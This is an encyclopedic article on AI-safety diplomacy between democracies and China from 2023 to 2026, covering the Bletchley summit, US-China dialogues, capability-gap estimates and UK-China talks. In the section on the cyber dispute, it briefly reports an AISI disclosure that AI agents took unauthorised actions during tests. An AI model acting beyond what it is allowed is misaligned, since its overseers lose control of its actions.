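# Dialogue with China and other non-democratic states on AI norms and safety

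## What the talks are about and who takes part

Since 2023, democratic governments have been talking to China, and to a lesser extent other non-democratic states, about the risks of artificial intelligence. The meetings range from summits with dozens of delegations to closed sessions between a few scientists. Substantial official contact began when Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China have since started their own dialogue. Supporters think some dangers from AI cross borders regardless of the politics of the states involved. Critics doubt that a rival will keep its word, or fear that the talks will give it technology and status.

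In most of these meetings, AI safety means preventing serious harm caused by AI misuse, accidents or loss of human control, though governments differ on what else the term covers. Much of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A non-democratic state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Freedom House, a US non-profit, rated China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Russia "Not Free" in its 2025 survey. The 2025 report from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg classed China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. It classed Russia as an electoral autocracy, which holds such elections but without the freedoms needed to make them competitive. The four states have very unequal roles in AI diplomacy. Saudi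 Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China, and they matter mostly as buyers of advanced chips and hosts of data centres. Russia did not sign the declaration and is relevant mainly because of the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, which AI diplomats now study as precedents.

### Three different aims

People who argue over whether to talk to China often have different talks in mind.

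Some talks aim at norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not they are legally binding. In November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A norm like this can work without inspectors because a breach would bring embarrassment or retaliation. Its wording therefore matters a good deal, and the two sides' wording differs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

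Other talks aim to reduce accidents and misunderstandings. They usually produce confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications or hotlines that lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons or technology. One example is the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, that as AI systems grow more autonomous, a government under cyberattack may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act. An incident channel would at least let it ask the other government.

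Limiting capabilities is a much larger undertaking, and the one closest to arms control. For example, both governments could agree to forbid their companies to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Washington and Beijing have announced no such pact, which would depend on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The United States does impose limits on China through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a new rule, which took effect on the day of the November meeting, requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms cannot use them through data centres there.

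Confusing these aims leads to bad arguments both for and against the talks. The possibility that China might cheat is a serious objection to a cap on training that nobody verifies, but a weak objection to a hotline, which does little harm if the other side never answers. Likewise, a working hotline is poor evidence that either country would accept a cap. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four purposes Bessent gave for the new US-China dialogue: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and opening a direct line for serious incidents. Keeping human judgement in control is a norm, and the other three are ways to avoid accidents. None of the four would cap what either country may build. Six months earlier, he had described the talks as a way to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which is closer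 to a limit, but one that would apply to third parties.

### Levels of dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, both sides send serving officials, as the United States and China did in Geneva in May 2024 for the first meeting of their intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state, but on AI they have mostly produced political statements that no court could enforce.

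Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. No one present can commit a government, but officials can test ideas without formally endorsing them and report the reactions back. Track 2 talks exclude officials. Participants can commit only themselves, so the talks produce papers, shared vocabulary and personal contacts. The longest-running example on AI is probably the dialogue between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to Xiao and colleagues, it has met 14 times since October 2019 and its output includes three reports on AI terminology. Such groups also do preparatory work for governments. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly describes how his Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, tested frameworks with Chinese counterparts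 in Shanghai and Beijing just before the two countries' presidents met in May 2026.

The labels fit China imperfectly because many of its "private" experts work for state universities or for think tanks close to the authorities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows Chinese AI policy, points out in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, whose researchers write on AI risk, has close ties to the national security apparatus. What is said at a Track 2 meeting with such people probably reaches the government faster than it would in the American equivalent, but the discussion may also be less candid.

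### Why China is the central case

No other non-democratic state makes models as close to the frontier as China's. Most of the 2026 measurements of that gap cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains that these models serve as a stand-in for China because its leading laboratories, with some exceptions, publish their models openly. The stand-in is rough because Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed and American companies also release open-weight models.

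The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models. In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from February 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched an American model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from November 2025. From the two tests together, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

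That figure covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from it. It is also not a prediction of whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results suggest this caution was wise. When AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Using its own index, the research institute Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October (*Open-weight models*). The methods differ, so the numbers do not form a trend, but they are little evidence that the gap is still closing.

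Epoch AI also produced the best-known estimate for general capability, reporting in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January. Its index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

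Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot tune their models for, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post describes its data as imperfect.

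Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. An average over such a long period is a poor guide to the gap on any given day. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The two findings need not conflict, because a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

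On most of these estimates, China is between a few months and a year behind. The practical case for including China in the talks is that if democracies restrained only their own companies, a Chinese model of similar ability might be free to download within a year or so, and no developer can recall published weights or restore safeguards that users have removed. The same estimates also support the opposite case. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a lead of months is easy to lose.

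### Whom a foreign negotiator meets in Beijing

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the usual first contact. It conducts formal dialogues, speaks for China at the United Nations and announces what leaders have agreed. Its Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, took press questions before the World AI Conference in July 2026 and presented China's governance proposals and its offers of help to developing countries (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The ministry does not license models or supervise the companies that make them.

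Inside China, much of that power lies with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass its security assessment before publicly releasing generative AI that could sway opinion. TC260, a standards committee that works closely with the regulator, wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which covers loss of human control as well as more ordinary hazards. Concordia AI was analysing a third version in September 2026. A negotiator who wants Chinese companies to test for a particular danger would eventually need to work with these bodies. A separate ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, handles industrial standards.

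The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes and research ethics, and one of its vice ministers represented China at Bletchley. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has also served as the working office of a Communist Party commission on science and technology, so its influence depends partly on the party leaders above it.

The Ministry of Commerce handles trade. It administers China's export controls and responds to American ones. After the chip rule of November 2026, it said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Its officials also deal with Washington through the new US-China Board of Trade. A deal that traded chips for safety commitments would have to go through the ministry, even if diplomats had already agreed to it.

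The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body that foreign safety institutes are most likely to meet, but it has the least control. Its founders, who include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Lab and two government-affiliated think tanks, launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Britain's AISI, by comparison, is part of a government department. CnAISDA claimed official backing, but when Concordia AI reviewed the launch, no government representative had publicly endorsed it, and its domestic mandate and ability to test models remained unclear. It can bring the right scientists to a meeting, but it has no evident authority to give companies orders.

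This division of labour affects what a summit can deliver. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". The problem also affects the United States. The roadmap stresses that senior American officials turn over every four years, and in November 2026 the US Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed publicly over chips.

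### The main official meetings, 2023 to 2026

China's representation has risen from a vice minister at Bletchley to a vice premier in Paris and Xi himself in Shanghai in 2026. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and were expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, with China present.
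- May 2024, Geneva: the US and Chinese governments hold their first dialogue on AI.
- May 2024, Seoul: South Korea and Britain host the second AI summit.
- November 2024, Lima: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control nuclear weapons.
- 10–11 February 2025, Paris: France and India host the AI Action Summit.
- 26–28 July 2025, Shanghai: Premier Li Qiang opens the World AI Conference.
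- October 2025, Busan: Trump and Xi meet, and both sides speak of cooperation on AI.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the fourth summit in the Bletchley series.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- July 2026, Shanghai: Xi attends the World AI Conference for the first time.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on the Super Intelligence Dialogue (in Chinese usage, the China-US AI Dialogue) and an incident channel.
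- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI.
- December 2026, Miami: Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit.

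## Why the UK invited China, and what its own talks have produced

When Rishi Sunak's government began planning an AI summit in 2023, ministers first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would come. By mid-September they were saying that China would be present "in some capacity". This account comes from China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in a state newspaper with an interest in the outcome. Without citing evidence, the editorial blamed American objections for the UK's hesitation, and it said bringing in a Chinese delegation merely to await other countries' decisions would be "ludicrous".

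On 19 September, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly announced that Britain had invited China to its AI summit. He had visited Beijing at the end of August, the most senior British minister to do so in five years, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, and the same day his deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that Beijing had accepted (LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023)). Sunak still would not promise that China would attend. The United States had just tightened its controls on chip exports, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw.

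### The arguments for the invitation

Cleverly's argument was about safety. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Harm from AI crosses borders, so a dangerous system built abroad can hurt people in Britain.
2. China is one of the countries most likely to build such systems.
3. British rules do not bind Chinese developers.
4. Therefore Britain cannot keep its own public safe if it leaves China out.

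The first step is hard to dispute, because none of the dangers Sunak described depends on the developer's nationality. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes at length from his speech, in which he talked about terrorists, cybercriminals and, in the most extreme case, people losing control of AI altogether.

The second step was weaker in 2023 than it is now. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University said then that the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot still lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even on questions in Chinese, but he thought heavy investment could soon change that (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The 2026 estimates of a gap of months suggest that Cleverly's premise has held up well.

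Even if excluding China makes Britain less safe, inviting it makes Britain safer only if the talks change something that Chinese officials or companies do. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was sceptical. He told Henshall and Gordon that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its wider contest with the United States. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took the opposite view, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. Both men were talking about the United States. Britain has less to offer China or withhold from it, so Drexel's doubt applies at least as strongly to British talks.

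Sunak put the case more cautiously than Cleverly, saying there could be no serious AI strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". A government can be right to try even if it fails, as long as trying has few drawbacks. Much of the dispute over the invitation was therefore about its drawbacks.

Other supporters were thinking about who would write the rules. They reasoned that international rules work badly when a leading developer has no part in them, and that China was already writing its own. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, argues that China had moved faster on regulation than the United States, the European Union or Britain. In October 2023, Xi also launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal for international cooperation on AI. These supporters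 concluded that Britain had to include China early if it wanted one set of rules rather than two.

The case for involving China early is debatable, because democracies could have agreed on rules among themselves first and approached China afterwards. The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, was already doing something similar and published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the summit. Trager doubted that working only with allies would succeed for long. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, also welcomed the invitation because he did not want to shut China out before talks had started. He accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to" and then go its own way.

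Another argument for inviting China was that it would raise Britain's standing. Britain wanted a leading role in AI governance, but its AI industry is far smaller than America's or China's. A summit attended by both countries would carry more weight than another meeting of allies, especially as several G7 leaders were staying away. Chatham House suggested before the event that Chinese participation would help the UK assert itself. This is a reasonable motive, but a summit can increase the host's influence without making anyone safer.

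US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage at the summit's opening session. Assessing its own event, the UK government later told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". A year later, Singer (2024) argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Britain had been well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. That role seems to have shrunk. The American and Chinese governments have talked directly since May 2024, in meetings that Britain did not host.

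### The objections and the government's replies

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to cancel the invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her letter. One of her several complaints was that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, which is an objection to the Chinese state's values.

The Bletchley text had so few specific obligations that China could hardly break it, and bad faith would have done Britain little harm. This weakens Truss's other objection, that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, but it also means that supporters of the invitation should be modest about what it achieved.

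Truss also said the invitation was inconsistent with Dowden's decision in 2020, when he was digital secretary, to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. She thought the same concerns should have kept China away from Bletchley. But the risks are different, because a company that supplies a phone network may gain lasting access to it, while a conference delegate hears only what other people choose to say. Her comparison would be much stronger if Britain had invited Chinese officials to help test advanced models.

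Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Britain did concede a seat and some prestige to China, and Wu used both. He told the opening session that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, a practice that benefits China. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, his delegation pressed for developing countries to have a larger say. None of this harmed Britain directly, but Duncan Smith was right that the platform had some value to China.

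A spying case made the timing of Cleverly's announcement awkward. Shortly before it, in September 2023, the press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak raised Chinese interference when he met Premier Li Qiang in New Delhi in September. Beijing called the allegation "completely fabricated". Prosecutors later charged the researcher and another man, who both denied wrongdoing, but dropped the case in September 2025 before trial.

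Critics saw the arrest as a reason to keep Chinese officials out of discussions about sensitive technology. Cleverly replied that Britain would protect its institutions, align with its partners and "engage where it is in the UK's national interest". This position is coherent, since a government can investigate suspected spies and still talk to the state it suspects of sending them. But Cleverly gave no test for deciding when engagement serves the national interest, so his position could justify almost any invitation.

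### Which sessions China attended

Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which the government had reserved for like-minded countries. Wu spoke on 1 November and did not appear in public on 2 November. China's science ministry then said he had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A University of Southampton commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), placed him in the "closed-door government leaders' meetings". Horsfall wrote that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks.

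British documents record two kinds of meeting on 2 November 2023. One was a session on testing advanced models, which Sunak chaired. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the government published that day, lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and ten AI companies. China was not among them and none of the companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent appear in the government's list of confirmed summit attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

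Dowden, Cleverly and Science Secretary Michelle Donelan ran separate roundtables on the same day. The summaries, published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), list the chairs but not the other participants. One of Donelan's roundtables covered a planned scientific report on AI, and countries were asked to nominate experts to advise on it. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), every country attending welcomed the report.

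Chinese officials therefore probably came on both days, with Wu joining one of the ministerial roundtables on the second. The direct evidence that he was there is his own ministry's account, but Britain declined to comment when it could have denied the claim. He may still have sat in on Sunak's session without joining its statement, but the documents establish that China was not a party to the testing plan.

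The accounts do not explain why China was absent. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries, which suggests that Britain kept China out. Reuters also reported that China did not back the testing agreement, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. Protocol is another possible reason, since Wu was junior to the other participants.

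Britain had a good security reason to keep China out of the testing group. Governments in the group planned to test new models for national security risks, before and after release, and to share the results when it was safe. A hostile state would want details of how far a model could help an attacker. Britain answered the strongest version of the Huawei objection by excluding China from this work while accepting its signature on general principles.

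However, membership of the testing group did not strictly depend on being a democracy. Singapore, which Freedom House rates only "Partly Free", took part. India, Brazil and Switzerland signed the Bletchley Declaration but were not in the group. "Like-minded" seems to have referred more to close security partners with something to contribute on AI than to democracies.

Wu's absence from the official photograph and handshakes, by contrast, protected no secrets. If his ministry's account is right, Britain wanted him to take part but was reluctant to be seen with him. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day, he said only that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. Wu's absence spared Sunak an awkward photograph, but it left the British public to learn about the meeting from Beijing.

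### What the Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is short and has no legal force.

The most important passage of the Bletchley Declaration describes the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They named misuse and failures of human control as sources of risk, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands what these models can do. China and the United States had not endorsed the same account of the problem before, and later negotiators could start from it.

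The countries' promises about what to do next were much looser. They agreed on an agenda of identifying the risks they all worried about, building a shared scientific understanding of them, and each developing their own policies according to the level of risk, including better tests and more public expertise. They accepted that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support an international research network, keep talking and meet again in 2024.

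The signatories said AI developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. They set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, and no government agreed to report accidents or let another government inspect its laboratories. The text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and a government could claim to have kept its commitments without changing anything at home.

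Sunak said afterwards that people who opposed inviting China and people who thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong. He had a point about the second group, though China agreed only to the looser of the summit's two main texts. China's signature doesn't prove the first group wrong, since they argued that an agreement with Beijing would be worth little.

What followed the summit is better evidence of its value. The scientific report went ahead under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. By October 2024, according to Singer, Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley, and senior officials were calling for measures to prevent loss of human control. It is hard to know how much the summit contributed to this, because several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew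 Yao, had co-authored a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI before the delegates arrived. Drexel also raised the possibility that Beijing was joining the safety discussion partly to gain time for its own developers.

### Why the Gulf states came and Russia did not

The government published its guest list without giving reasons, so any explanation of why it invited Saudi Arabia and the UAE is partly guesswork. The UAE had a claim as an AI developer because the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which was also invited, had released Falcon, one of the best-known open-weight models of 2023. Saudi Arabia had less to show, but so did Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which were also on the list. Britain evidently wanted a spread of regions as well as the leading AI powers.

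Inviting Russia would have been close to unthinkable. It had invaded Ukraine, a guest at the summit, the year before, and Britain was supporting Ukraine and imposing sanctions on Moscow. Cleverly's argument for inviting leading AI nations also did not apply to Russia, which was not one of them. Excluding Russia is harder to reconcile with the broader idea that risks cross borders, since a state does not need to build the best models to misuse them.

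Like China, the two Gulf monarchies signed the general principles and were absent from the testing statement.

### Direct talks between London and Beijing

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 continued the policy. Foreign Secretary David Lammy met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 18 October 2024. The UK government's *Readout* of the meeting listed "the safe use of AI" as an area for cooperation, alongside climate change, development and global health. Lammy still raised the UK's complaints about Russia's war in Ukraine, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the imprisonment of Jimmy Lai, a British national.

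Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, used the visit to propose an agenda that drew three ideas from a statement by Chinese and Western scientists: arrangements for AI safety authorities to contact each other in an emergency, a framework for stopping work on models that reach certain levels of risk, and funding for independent research on verification. He also advised Britain to check every technical exchange carefully, in case it improved China's AI.

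At first there was little sign of a regular channel for AI talks between Britain and China. In January 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about AI governance during a debate on Britain's economic dialogue with China. Spencer Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied by letter, listing AISI, an agreement with its American counterpart, and British activities in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He did not mention any bilateral AI talks with China.

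The two governments held their first AI dialogue four months later, on 20 May 2025 in Beijing. The chairs were Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, director of international science and technology at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Chinese side included the Cyberspace Administration, the ministries for technology and industry, and the state planning agency. Several of these bodies have real power over AI companies. Britain sent officials from its science ministry, which contains AISI, its trade and foreign ministries, and the Cabinet Office.

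The published results were thin. Both sides supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation", and agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance. They also promised to advance the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement, and to help developing countries build their AI skills. Helping developing countries is a long-standing Chinese priority. The statement does not mention model testing, frontier AI or any of Singer's three proposals.

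The talks may still have covered frontier risks. The only official account at the time was Chinese, and Concordia AI thought in *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) that British officials might well have raised them. It also saw the talks as a possible way for China to stay in contact with a major Western government while its dialogue with Washington appeared to have stalled. A few days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had called for international work on testing AI for risks, while complaining that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far. On the public record, the dialogue opened a line between officials but produced no joint project.

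AI then featured unevenly in higher-level meetings. In January 2026, Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit China in eight years. The British summary of his talks with Premier Li, *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), covers trade, services, security and climate change but not AI. Such summaries are selective, and this one covers a single meeting from a longer visit, but AI was evidently not a main item there.

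It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met again that spring. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first. The chairs and ministries are the same as in the first meeting, and the results are nearly identical, so MLex, a regulatory news service, may have republished the old statement with a new date.

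Two details in the MLex item suggest that there was a second round of talks in 2026. It says the talks took place on a Wednesday, which is correct for 20 May in 2026 but not in 2025. It also gives Jones a different title, director of technology and analysis. But an automated summary could have worked out the weekday from the publication date, and two translators could easily render one job title differently. The item is also timed at 12:37 in Beijing, which is early for a statement on talks that had supposedly just finished. A yearly meeting with the same officials and a stock communiqué would be normal in diplomacy, so a second round is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if it happened, the reported results add nothing to those of 2025.

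Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper travelled to Beijing and Shenzhen in early June 2026. On 2 June she held the 11th UK-China Strategic Dialogue, a regular meeting of foreign ministers, with Wang. ECNS's *China, UK to enhance relations* (2026) reported that she offered closer cooperation on AI, trade, finance, energy and climate change. Wang asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies and for Britain to "reasonably define the boundaries of security concerns". A statement on the trip, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* (2026), instead grouped AI with freedom of navigation in the Strait of Hormuz and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

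*Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (Birbeck, 2026) reports that Cooper told a business audience in Shenzhen, home of Huawei and Tencent, that growing cooperation on technology and AI was one of the main reasons for her visit. At Bletchley, AI safety had meant preventing catastrophes. By 2026 the two governments were also discussing AI as an industry in which they might do business, and it is rarely clear from the brief public accounts whether they meant safety or business. The distinction matters because commercial cooperation can grow without making either country safer, and it carries more risk of passing on useful technology.

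### The dispute over Chinese AI and hacking

In November 2026, the two governments argued in public about AI. On 3 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that China, Russia and other states were "highly likely" to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80 to 90%. The NCSC also judged that China probably intended to use AI against critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, and was the country best placed to do so. AFP's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China* quotes both passages.

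Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded the next day by accusing Britain of smearing China without evidence and using hacking as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI. According to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, she warned that this would damage Britain's credibility in "global cooperation on AI safety governance". She wanted countries to draw up new international rules on such risks through the United Nations.

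Her complaint about evidence is partly fair, because outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind the warning. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of threats up to 2028, says that its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. But the passages she objected to were a forecast and a judgement about intentions. One would expect specific proof if they had accused China of a particular attack.

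Holding back Chinese companies was probably not the NCSC's main purpose either. Its press release, *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in their defences.

Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy argued that Western countries had done most to turn AI into a weapon and wanted to stop others from developing a deterrent. Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* supported this by citing a Financial Times report that the American company Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency to deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. It also cited a disclosure by Britain's AISI that agents running on American models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. These are fair points about Western conduct, but they do not contradict the NCSC, since both sides may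 be preparing to use AI for cyberattacks.

The quarrel is a small test of whether Britain and China can keep AI safety separate from the rest of their relationship. Mao tied Britain's standing on AI safety to what its intelligence services say about China, much as Drexel had predicted in 2023. But neither AFP nor Global Times reported any threat to end the bilateral talks, so the damage may have been only verbal. The warning also strengthens the case for an incident channel between London and Beijing, which the published results of their AI dialogue do not include.

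## China at the AI summits and the United Nations

China took part in the three AI summits that followed Bletchley Park, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but signed only the Paris and New Delhi texts. It endorsed the first international document on military AI, in 2023, but not the next two.

### How a summit declaration is made

The host country drafts a text and sends it to the other governments. Their officials send back objections, and the host revises the text until most of the governments can accept every sentence. Each government then decides whether to sign it.

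EU papers show that the substance of the New Delhi summit's declaration was settled before leaders met in February 2026. In mid-January, officials told member states that the European Commission intended to join discussions on a text, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February, member states had a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with a blank for the number of countries and "A, B, C" in place of the signatories' names. The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted nine days later differs from that draft only in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar.

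The declaration came out a day late, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The wording was already settled, so the delay may have been about who would sign.

This way of working tends to produce vague text. A host wants as many signatures as possible, and the easiest way to meet an objection is to soften or delete the sentence that caused it. The New Delhi declaration, an extreme case, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". Its signatories mostly "take note" of charters, playbooks and guiding principles that others have written.

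A broad group of countries can still agree on a text with substance. At Bletchley, China and the United States both accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, although they promised little in response. The New Delhi text is vague about both the dangers and states' duties.

### What each government signed

The table includes the meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The Bletchley series covers civilian AI.

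| Meeting | Text | China | UK | US | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | Seoul Declaration | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | About 60 countries |
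| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | About 90 countries and organisations |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Signed | Signed | Signed | Nearly 60 countries |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | 61 countries |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | 45 countries |

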